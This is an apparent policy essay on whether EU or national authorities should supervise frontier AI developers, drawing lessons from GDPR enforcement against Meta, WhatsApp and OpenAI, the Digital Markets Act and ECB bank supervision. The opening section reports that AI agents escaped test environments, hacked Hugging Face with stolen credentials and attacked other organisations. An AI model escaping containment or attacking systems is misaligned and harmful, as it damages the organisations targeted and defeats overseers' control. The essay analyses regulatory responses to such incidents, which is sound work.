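# Central or national supervision of frontier AI developers, with lessons from EU data protection, digital markets and banking regulators

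## Why it matters who supervises a firm that operates everywhere

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other firms' products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The few such companies each offer much the same models in every country where they do business, while public authorities mostly have powers in one territory and under one set of laws. So when a frontier developer breaks a rule, or has a safety incident that affects several countries, somebody has to settle which authority investigates and which decides. In the European Union, supervision could go to a central body, to the 27 member states' own authorities, or to some mix of the two. The EU has already tried all of these on other large cross-border firms: internet companies under its data protection law, platforms under the Digital Markets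 Act, and banks under the European Central Bank (ECB).

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Anthropic said that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

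In the United States, 15 state attorneys general wrote jointly to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records and to stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe. California is not among the signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general sued separately on 16 November, asking a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits.

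The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, handled the matter in Brussels. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers this conduct at all, a problem Luca Bertuzzi raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests.

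None of these authorities can decide the matter for the others. OpenAI could satisfy the 15 states and still lose in a San Francisco court, and neither outcome would bind the Commission.

### What supervisors do

Supervision consists of four tasks: collecting information, testing, ordering changes and fining.

A supervisor first needs information, because the firm knows what happened and the supervisor usually doesn't. The standard tool is the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. *Article 91* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a request to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first such requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI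 Office's first requests for information*.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates what can happen when a firm and an authority disagree about how much the firm must hand over. The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but then answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Boone reports OpenAI's response that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with the state. No court has yet ruled on who is right.

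The AI Act also obliges firms to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, though it leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

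Testing means examining the product itself instead of relying on the firm's account of it. The European Commission can test an AI model through a programming interface or by reading its source code, and it may appoint outside experts to do so, according to the summary of *Article 92* on its website. Orders range from requiring better safeguards to withdrawing the model from the market. Fines give firms a reason to comply. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

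The same body does not have to do all four tasks. National staff can gather the evidence and a central board can make the decision, or a central laboratory can test a model and national authorities can act on the results. Much of the difference between supervisory systems comes from how they divide these tasks.

### How EU law divides the work

Member states implement EU law by default. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges them to adopt the national measures needed to implement binding EU acts. Where those acts need uniform conditions for implementation, it provides for implementing powers at EU level, normally for the Commission. *Inconsistent administrative enforcement of EU law at Member State level* (Jancewicz, Van Cleynenbreugel and Bois, 2024) interprets the article as leaving enforcement to the member states too, apart from exceptional cases. Each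 country chooses its authority and equips it as it sees fit, unless a specific EU law sets further requirements.

Another treaty provision, Article 197, makes effective implementation a matter of common interest and lets the EU help national administrations build capacity, but gives it no power to harmonise how countries organise them. Jancewicz and colleagues point out that the treaty standard is effective implementation, not consistent implementation. EU legislators have instead set requirements for national authorities one sector at a time. For example, data protection authorities must be independent, while the EU's consumer protection rules require a competent authority but specify little about its design. Budgets also differ from country to country.

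Central supervision is therefore an exception that legislators have to create in each law. The AI Act of 2024 creates it for general-purpose AI models, where the Commission alone enforces the rules. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a tool for screening job candidates. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid model and reports researchers' warning that its large national part could lead to uneven enforcement. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries.

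Even inside the EU, one product can have several supervisors, because the supervisor depends on which law applies. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the social network X, which has Grok built in. Ireland's data protection authority then opened its own inquiry on behalf of the whole EU under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as DW reported.

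Three existing EU systems stand for the main options.

Under the GDPR, the data protection authority of the country where a firm has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it, a rule known as the one-stop-shop. If other affected authorities object and cannot agree with the lead authority, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

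The European Commission is the sole enforcer of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It designates the largest platform companies as gatekeepers and takes decisions against them, with national authorities in a supporting role.

The EU created the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), in which the ECB directly supervises the euro area's significant banks. Joint supervisory teams of staff from the ECB and the national supervisors do the daily work.

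### Arguments for central and for national supervision

The usual argument for centralising supervision begins with harm that crosses borders, such as the sexualised images produced by Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that the chatbot had produced more than three million of them in under two weeks. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) compares how authorities in at least eight countries responded. Britain opened a formal investigation and Australia sent questions. Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images, and Malaysia blocked the chatbot until X added safeguards. The regulators agreed on principles, in Jahangir's account, but they coordinated little and their laws and timetables differed, so users' protection depended on where they lived.

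A national regulator may also be too lenient with a firm based in its own country. The country that hosts a firm's European headquarters gains jobs and tax revenue, while the people the firm harms live all over the continent. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford student paper, gives the standard example. Meta argued that its contract with users let it process their data for behavioural advertising without separate consent. The Irish authority accepted this in a draft decision, other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish position. Ireland then fined Meta 390 million euros. The case shows that two authorities can read the same law in opposite ways. It is weaker evidence of favouritism, since a regulator can hold a mistaken legal view in good faith, and the board corrected the result.

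The shortage of experts is probably the strongest argument for central supervision of AI. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and regulators compete with developers to hire them. Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Split among 27 national authorities, those 40 would come to one or two each. A central supervisor can also pool outside advice. The Commission's scientific panel draws on independent experts from across Europe and from outside the public sector, and it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

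Defenders of national power also have good arguments, some of which rest on the same cases. When several authorities can act, one that is slow, captured or wrong does not decide the outcome for everyone. Malaysia did not need anyone's consent to block Grok, and its regulator says it obtained additional safeguards within weeks. The American response to the Hugging Face hack looks untidy, but California could sue without waiting for the 15 states or for Washington.

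Accountability is also an argument for supervision by authorities closer to the public. Voters elect most American state attorneys general. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a federal override of state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They argued that states must remain able to use their existing laws and develop new approaches. The letter deserves slightly less weight because they were defending their own powers.

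*EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (de Streel and Meyers, 2025) makes the case for letting member states experiment. It was written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, and the project's supporters included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The paper argues that if a firm can get approval in one member state and then sell in all of them, countries can try different approaches and the better ones will attract more applicants. Its example is the regulation of fibre networks, where France and Spain found a good method that the rest of the EU later adopted. But lax supervision attracts applicants too, so competition between regulators produces both useful experiments and lenient home authorities, with no built-in way to separate the two.

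De Streel and Meyers raise the possibility of a European digital agency for firms that operate across the EU, with the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) for banks as a possible model. National regulators would still handle complaints, resolve disputes, check compliance locally and perhaps supervise smaller firms. De Streel and Meyers credit the SSM with a level playing field and a fuller view of each bank, but note that national differences in supervisory culture persist within it.

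The remaining argument for national supervision is local knowledge, and its weight depends on the task. A model that can break out of a test environment in one country can do so in another, so separate tests by 27 national authorities would mostly repeat each other. The harm a model causes in use varies more between countries, and a national authority is more likely to understand a complaint in the local language about, for example, a chatbot's advice on local voting rules. The case for centralising supervision of frontier developers is therefore stronger for examining models than for finding out what they have done to people.

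### Four tests and the idea of a bottleneck

Four tests make it possible to compare systems as different as bank supervision and data protection.

Supervision is consistent across countries when authorities interpret the law in the same way and impose comparable penalties for the same conduct, wherever the affected people live. Inconsistency is easy to notice when authorities disagree about the law, as they did over Meta's contract, but harder to notice when they all agree on the law and only some of them enforce it.

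A supervisor's resources have to be measured against those of the firms it supervises. A staff of 140 may be too small to oversee a company that faces a possible fine in the billions and can spend accordingly on lawyers and engineers. Skill matters as much as headcount, because an authority that cannot run its own tests has to rely on the results the developer reports.

Time to a decision runs from the complaint, or the opening of a case, to a binding decision. Requests for information and announcements of an investigation do not end this period. The measure has a weakness, because a hasty decision saves no time if a court later annuls it.

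An independent supervisor must be able to decide against the firm and against the wishes of governments, including the one that appoints or funds it. Central bodies are not automatically independent. The Commission supervises companies, but it also proposes laws, runs industrial policy and negotiates with foreign powers, and de Streel and Meyers warn that its geopolitical priorities may conflict with impartial regulation.

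A bottleneck is a point where cases wait because only one authority can move them on. An authority that takes three years over a case is slow, but it is a bottleneck only if the law forbids other authorities to take up the case. Bottlenecks usually arise when an authority has exclusive competence, a legal power that only it may use, and more cases than it can handle.

Either a national or a central supervisor can become a bottleneck. A national lead authority can hold up a case for the whole EU by not producing a draft decision. The AI Office could also hold up cases on general-purpose models, because no national authority may enforce those rules in its place. Giving a second authority the power to act would remove the bottleneck, but the two authorities could then decide the same question differently.

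## The GDPR one-stop-shop: a national lead authority with a board above it

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 to companies and public bodies that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Under its one-stop-shop, a firm with users in all 27 member states deals with one regulator, the lead authority, and people can complain to the regulator in their own country.

### How a cross-border case proceeds

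A man in Italy who believes that a Swedish streaming service has misused his data can complain to the Italian authority, in Italian. The Italian authority passes the complaint to its Swedish counterpart, because the firm has its main establishment in Sweden. Under Article 56 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the Swedish authority leads the case and is the firm's only contact for its cross-border processing. An American or Chinese company's main establishment is normally the European office that makes its decisions about data, so the company can choose its supervisor by choosing where to put that office.

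As an exception, a national authority may handle a case itself if the case concerns only an office in its country or substantially affects people only there. It must tell the lead authority, which then has three weeks to decide whether to take the case over.

The investigation comes next, and it has no deadline. Articles 60 to 66 of the GDPR require the lead authority to share relevant information with the authorities of other affected countries, called concerned authorities. A concerned authority that asks for help must get an answer within a month, and several authorities can investigate together. But only the lead authority can write the draft decision that moves the case forward. It must do so "without delay", a phrase the GDPR does not define.

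Once the lead authority circulates its draft, concerned authorities have four weeks to submit a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none of them objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB, but the GDPR again sets no time limit for doing so.

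Under Article 65, the EDPB has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can give itself a second month in complex cases. If it still has no decision, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, with the chair breaking a tie. The EDPB tells the lead authority what to find and whether to raise the fine. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision that follows the EDPB's, and imposes any fine itself.

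The fixed periods add up to about five months. The lead authority's own steps, which are the investigation, the draft decision and the referral to the EDPB, have no numerical time limit and can take years.

Article 66 lets concerned authorities act when the lead authority is slow. In exceptional circumstances, an authority can impose urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, and it can ask the EDPB for a binding decision, which is due within two weeks. Norway's authority did this in 2023 over Meta's behavioural advertising. The EDPB sided with Norway and instructed the Irish authority to impose final measures, which Meta is now contesting in court, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Hamburg's authority had tried the same procedure against Facebook in 2021 but failed to convince the EDPB. An authority has to show that the matter cannot wait, which is difficult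 when a practice has been going on for years.

### Two large cases: WhatsApp and Meta's data transfers

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of the cases against large technology companies. In December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users of WhatsApp, it opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The Irish regulator sent its draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *GDPR* (2026). The draft proposed a fine of 30 to 50 million euros.

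Several authorities objected, and negotiations failed. Ireland referred the dispute to the EDPB on 3 June 2021. On 28 July the EDPB required Ireland to find additional violations and impose a much higher fine, as PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* reports. Ireland issued its final decision in August, imposing a reprimand, corrective measures and fines totalling 225 million euros, according to eucrim's *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*.

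The case took 32 months, and the other authorities did not see a draft until 24 months had passed. About four more months passed between the end of the objection period and the referral. The EDPB then took eight weeks. The stages without a deadline therefore made the case long, and the disagreement between authorities took far less time than the investigation.

The dispute over Meta's data transfers was about the penalty. Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The Irish authority opened an inquiry in August 2020, but a challenge by Meta in the Irish courts delayed it for several months. In its draft decision of July 2022, the authority found the transfers unlawful and proposed ordering Meta to suspend them. It did not propose a fine because it considered one disproportionate on top of the suspension.

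Some of the other authorities wanted Meta fined for past violations as well. The EDPB agreed in April 2023, and in May Ireland fined the company 1.2 billion euros, then the largest fine under the GDPR. Meta has asked the EU courts to annul the EDPB's decision, and the case was still open when the EDPB published its report for 2025.

In both cases the EDPB changed the result drastically. In one, the fine rose from zero to 1.2 billion euros because other countries had a say. This is good evidence that review by a board can make enforcement more consistent. It also suggests how much the outcome would have depended on one country's views without the board.

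### Whether firms can challenge the EDPB

The EDPB decides the dispute but the national authority issues the fine, so it was unclear which court should hear a firm's complaint. WhatsApp contested the Irish decision in the Irish courts and also asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB decision it was based on.

In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case. It held that the EDPB's decision was an intermediate step that did not directly concern WhatsApp, and that the company could challenge only the final Irish decision, before a national court. WhatsApp appealed, and on 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its favour. The Court held that WhatsApp could challenge the EDPB's decision directly, because the EDPB is an EU body, its decision definitively settled the issues referred to it, and the Irish authority had no discretion to reach another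 result. The case went back to the General Court for a ruling on the merits, so more than seven years after the inquiry began, the EU courts had not yet considered whether WhatsApp broke the law.

The ruling probably allows other firms to challenge the EDPB's binding decisions too. The EDPB lists seven further actions by Meta companies and TikTok against such decisions as ongoing. The General Court has treated non-binding opinions differently, refusing in April 2025 to hear Meta's challenge to one on "consent or pay", the practice of offering users a choice between tracking and a subscription. Meta has appealed.

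The Irish authority has also sued the EDPB. In three decisions of December 2022 on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the EDPB had told the authority to investigate matters it had left out. The authority argued that the EDPB had no power to do this, but lost in January 2025. The EDPB can now make a lead authority widen an investigation, but only after the lead authority has sent the other authorities a draft decision and one of them has objected.

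### The enforcement record

National authorities reach consensus in the vast majority of cross-border cases, according to the EDPB's *Cooperation between authorities*, so few become disputes. The EDPB reports that in 2025 the authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases, started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and adopted 572 final decisions. Cases and procedures were both up from 2024, when there were 350 and 982 respectively, according to Mondaq. A final decision doesn't necessarily establish a violation, because the EDPB's register also includes amicable resolutions.

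Between 2020 and 2023 the EDPB settled nine disputes under Article 65, eight of them from Irish cases. It adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it interprets as progress in building consensus. That is plausible, and one large case supports it. In May 2025 Ireland fined TikTok 530 million euros over data transfers to China, and no other authority objected to the draft. But disputes could also have stopped because fewer large drafts were reaching the other authorities, or because those authorities had grown tired of objecting.

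Large cases remain slow even without a dispute. The TikTok inquiry, which began in September 2021, took more than three and a half years. The case about Meta's contract with its users, in which the EDPB overruled Ireland, took more than four.

Fines depend heavily on where firms are based. Ireland issued only four fines in 2025, but they made up about 46% of the total amount fined, as the selection below from the EDPB's table shows.

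| Country | Number of fines, 2025 | Total (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | 530.8 |
| France | 84 | 486.9 |
| Germany | 499 | 48.1 |
| Spain | 324 | 45.2 |
| Italy | 190 | 15.0 |
| Slovakia | 542 | 0.5 |
| Luxembourg | 7 | 0.2 |

One or two decisions can make up most of a country's total fines. TikTok's fine accounts for nearly all of Ireland's total. France's comes mostly from fines on Google and the fashion retailer Shein over cookies, which fall under a separate EU law without a one-stop-shop, so the French authority could act without waiting for another country's authority. Luxembourg averaged 124 million euros a year between 2018 and 2023, second only to Ireland's 476 million, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day*. Over six years that adds up to about 746 million euros, the size of Luxembourg's 2021 fine on Amazon.

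For this reason, total fines are a poor measure of how active an authority is. The number of fines is not much better, since 542 small Slovak fines and four large Irish ones involve different kinds of work. noyb calculates that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities across the EU end in a fine.

### Complaints that end without a decision

The best-known criticism of the Irish authority is that 99.93% of complaints to it end without a decision. The figure comes from *Irish DPC "handles" 99,93% of GDPR complaints, without decision?* (2021) by noyb, a campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, who has brought many of the cases against Meta. noyb divided the six or seven formal decisions that the authority planned for 2021 by the more than 10,000 complaints it had reported for 2020, which gives a decision rate of at most 0.07%.

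This calculation is rough because it compares one year's plan with the previous year's complaints, most of which came from within Ireland and had nothing to do with the one-stop-shop. A better count gives much the same result. According to noyb (2023), the Irish authority received 19,581 complaints in its first five years under the GDPR and issued 37 formal decisions, only eight of which arose from a complaint. On that count, about 0.04% of complaints led to a formal decision, though people disagree about how to interpret the figure.

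Helen Dixon, then head of the Irish authority, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that Irish law did not oblige her office to produce a decision on any complaint. The GDPR requires authorities to "handle" complaints, and she argued that they can do so without issuing a decision. noyb disputes this, citing the right to appeal when an authority rejects a complaint or fails to act on it.

The Data Protection Commission processed 11,091 new cases in 2024 and resolved 10,510, including some from earlier years, while 2,357 moved on to formal complaint handling, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Many of the people who contact it have asked a company for a copy of their data and received no reply or an unsatisfactory one. A formal decision would add little for those who get their data after a call from the regulator.

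Amicable settlement is also common in cross-border cases. The Irish authority used it to close 83% of the cross-border complaints it received, according to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023). The practice is based largely on national law. The digital rights group Access Now (2022) points out that the GDPR mentions amicable settlement only in Recital 131, which is part of its non-binding preamble, and only for particular one-stop-shop cases.

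Settlement works badly when a complaint is about how a company treats all its users. The company can satisfy the complainant and continue the practice with everyone else, without any authority ruling on whether it is legal. Members of the campaign group Ekō complained in Norway, Spain and Germany that Meta ignored their objections to direct marketing. In *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*, Ekō alleges that the Irish authority misused the procedure by trying to close one of these complaints as an amicable settlement.

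The authority also answers its critics by pointing to its fines, which it said made up two-thirds of the European total for 2022. That is a fair reply to the charge that it does nothing, but the EDPB deserves part of the credit. In the contract case, Ireland's draft proposed fining Facebook 28 to 36 million euros, and the final fine was 210 million.

Neither side's figures settle the matter. noyb's figure does not distinguish complaints resolved by a phone call from complaints nobody looked at, and the Irish authority's totals do not show how many complainants were happy with the result.

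### Why the large cases were slow

There are several possible reasons why large cases took so long and often ended in disputes, and they call for different remedies.

Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Twitter and at least eight other large firms fell under the Irish authority, according to the *2023 DPA report* by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. Amazon and PayPal were in Luxembourg, and Netflix and Uber were in the Netherlands. According to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*, Ireland accounted for 21% of all complaints that authorities refer to one another, and in 2021 it had yet to resolve 98% of its big technology cases. Ireland has about 1% of the EU's population, and its authority's budget was 19.1 million euros at the time. The concentration of firms in Ireland can explain a backlog, but not why a draft decision contained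 a fine that most other authorities found far too low.

The GDPR says little about how an authority should run an investigation, so each authority follows its own country's administrative law. Countries differ on when a firm may see the file, what a complainant may comment on and what counts as a draft decision. These differences cause friction between authorities and partly explain why Ireland settles complaints on which another country would issue a decision. They probably matter less in an inquiry that the lead authority opens and runs itself, as with WhatsApp.

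**Missing deadlines** fit the pattern of delay best, since the delays occurred in the stages that had none. But a missing deadline only allows an authority to be slow, whether the authority is overloaded or reluctant to act.

Critics cite the EDPB's repeated corrections as evidence that Ireland did not want to act against its largest companies. The Irish Times reports ICCL's finding that the EDPB overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in cross-border investigations, but ICCL counted only eight Irish decisions, so 75% would be six. noyb says that votes of Ireland against the 26 other countries are "not uncommon". Dixon told the parliamentary committee that some authorities criticising Ireland had opposed the one-stop-shop from the start and had political motives.

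The low draft fines are evidence that the authority took a more lenient approach, and a staff shortage does not explain them. Whether favouritism caused this leniency is a question about the authority's independence. The TikTok fine suggests that the authority changed its approach after the EDPB had overruled it several times.

Concentration and a lack of deadlines explain most of the delay, and differences in enforcement philosophy explain most of the disputes. Adding deadlines alone would not change the concentration or the differences in philosophy.

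### What changes in April 2027

The EU has so far responded mainly with deadlines and earlier consultation. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* sets common procedural rules for cross-border cases. It applies from 2 April 2027 and covers complaints lodged, investigations opened and disputes referred after that date. The old rules still apply to cases already under way until they reach the EDPB.

| Step | Limit in the GDPR | Limit under the new regulation |
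|---|---|---|
| Pass the complaint to the lead authority | None | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms its role | None | 6 weeks |
| Summary of key issues for the other authorities | No such step | 3 months after confirmation |
| Draft decision | "Without delay" | 15 months after confirmation, plus up to 12 in complex cases |
| Objections to the draft | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Referral to the EDPB or revised draft | None | 3 months |
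| EDPB decision | 1 month, at most about 2.5 | The same, after a check of up to 4 weeks |
| Final decision after the EDPB's | 1 month | 1 month |

Simple cases have a shorter procedure, with a draft due within 12 months. The lead authority can use it when previous decisions answer the legal questions, unless another authority objects.

The summary of key issues may matter more than the deadlines. At present, the concerned authorities may not learn until the draft stage, two years into a case, that the lead authority has not investigated what they care about. Under the new rules, they see the main facts, the legal issues and the planned scope within a few months and have four weeks to comment. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. This safeguard does not cover inquiries that an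 authority opens on its own initiative, like the one into WhatsApp.

The regulation will also stop authorities, including Ireland's, from relying on Dixon's argument in cross-border cases that they can handle a complaint without deciding it. It provides that the handling of a complaint "shall always lead to a decision" that the complainant can challenge in court. Authorities may still resolve complaints early, but only those about individual rights such as access and erasure, and only if they have evidence that the violation has ended. The complainant then has four weeks to object.

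The new limits are not very demanding when applied to past large cases. The WhatsApp draft took 24 months and the one on Meta's transfers took 23, both longer than the 15-month limit but comfortably within the extended limit of 27. Under the new rules, a complex complaint that ends in a dispute can lawfully take a little over three years from start to finish.

The consequences of missing a deadline are also mild. A late step remains valid, as does the final decision. This sensibly protects a fine from annulment on a technicality, but it leaves complainants and other authorities to press for timely action. A court has to take a missed deadline into account when a complainant sues an authority for inaction. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, a concerned authority that had warned of a need to act can impose provisional measures in its own country without having to prove urgency.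 This improves on Article 66 as it stands, provided that national authorities are willing to use the power against another authority.

### The proposal for a central authority

The legal scholars Brito Bastos and Pałka argue that no procedural reform can repair the one-stop-shop for the largest cases, though they would keep it for ordinary ones. If a Hungarian pizzeria sends unwanted advertising to customers in Austria, the case requires little more than two authorities that talk to each other. Meta's advertising affects people in every member state and raises legal questions on which authorities can disagree in good faith, and Meta chose its own supervisor. They call cases like Meta's "cases of common European concern" and want an EU authority to decide them.

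That authority would by default handle cases above some threshold, for instance those that affect three-quarters of the member states, or at least ten million users in six or more of them. It could also take over smaller cases that pose serious risks and hand large but simple ones back to national authorities. Merger control already works similarly, with the European Commission deciding on mergers that have an EU-wide dimension.

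Brito Bastos and Pałka base their argument on law as well as efficiency. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a fundamental right and requires an independent authority to monitor compliance. They infer that the EU must create authorities that can do this effectively. If the way the system divides the work prevents national authorities from doing so in the largest cases, the treaties require a central authority, and legislators can choose only its form. In their view, the Commission would not qualify because it is not independent in the sense the Charter demands. They suggest a new agency, or new powers for the EDPB or for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

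The constitutional argument depends on the claim that only centralisation can work, which is open to doubt. Brito Bastos and Pałka wrote about the Commission's 2023 proposal for procedural rules before legislators strengthened it and before the EDPB went two years without a dispute to settle. France's cookie fines suggest that another remedy is to let several national authorities act against the same firm. This would remove the single point of contact that firms value and risk conflicting decisions, but it would not require a new EU body.

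There is also a legal obstacle, the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. It limits how much discretion legislators can give to EU agencies that the treaties do not mention. Brito Bastos and Pałka argue that the limit should not apply because the treaties do mention independent data protection authorities. But the provision does not say that any of these must be an EU authority, and a company facing a billion-euro fine would test the point in court.

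They concede that their dividing line between central and national cases may look circular, since a case is of common European concern if the central authority considers that it can protect people better than national ones. This flexibility would help when a small start-up does something dangerous, but it would also leave firms and complainants unsure who is in charge and give authorities something new to argue about at the start of a case. A fixed threshold would avoid those problems, but it would send some trivial cases to the central authority and miss some serious ones.

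Finally, a central authority would make the concentration problem worse. Every large case in the EU would go to one body instead of mostly to Ireland, and the other authorities could lose their right to object to its drafts, which led to higher fines for WhatsApp and Meta. The EDPB's secretariat, a natural starting point for such a body, supported the board with 47 staff in 2025, and its head considers that too few for its existing work. Centralising the cases would remove the dependence on one country's enforcement philosophy, but it would speed them up only if the new authority had more capacity than Ireland's and deadlines it had to meet.

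## What happened when national data protection authorities took on AI developers

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the AI Act was still a draft, and the AI Office would have no enforcement powers for more than three and a half years. The GDPR already applied, because developers train chatbots on text about real people and users share personal information with them. Data protection authorities therefore became Europe's first supervisors of frontier developers. OpenAI then had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority, and each national authority could act against it in its own country.

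### Italy's emergency order

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides its concern about the bug, the Garante doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for using people's data, informed them properly or checked users' ages, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT.

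Italy banned ChatGPT ten days after the incident, which is very fast by GDPR standards. The next day, Wery (2023) argued in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* that the order was thinly reasoned and missed the fundamental questions AI raises under the GDPR.

The order did, however, get OpenAI to change its product. On 11 April the authority suspended the ban and told OpenAI to take measures that included an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced age verification, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The timing supports the article's view that OpenAI probably would not have made these changes voluntarily.

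### OpenAI moves to Dublin

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations. The Polish one followed a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about biographical details that ChatGPT had made up. In April 2023 the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate the national cases. Its report of May 2024 contained only "preliminary views", because the investigations were ongoing.

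By then OpenAI had a lead authority, in Ireland. It had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and opened a Dublin office that September. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported that OpenAI then told users the subsidiary would provide ChatGPT in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland from 15 February 2024. On that date the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment under the GDPR.

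Several other authorities then sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, a representative of one national authority said shortly after Italy fined OpenAI that the authority's own decision was ready and would be published imminently. By March 2026, only Italy's authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

### The Italian fine and the Rome judgment

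Italy had formally opened proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, 20 days before the Irish recognition. When Ireland took over as lead authority, the Italian authority sent it the material on continuing infringements and kept the material on those it considered finished.

On 2 November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to the authority, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had not adequately informed people about the use of their data and had no age verification. OpenAI had also not run the information campaign ordered in 2023, so the authority ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

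OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and in March 2025 a Rome judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, almost three years after the bug, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that Italy no longer had the power to decide.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a firm acquires its first EU establishment in the middle of a case. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which it treated as authoritative guidance although it is not binding. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. On this reading, Italy had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have handed all of it to Ireland in February.

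The Italian authority replied that the opinion covers only continuing infringements. But the opinion says the issue arises "mainly" with those, so the court inferred that it can also arise with finished ones. The court also objected that if the power to decide depended on whether an infringement was over, judges would have to examine the merits before they knew whether the right authority had acted. Several authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case, as had happened here.

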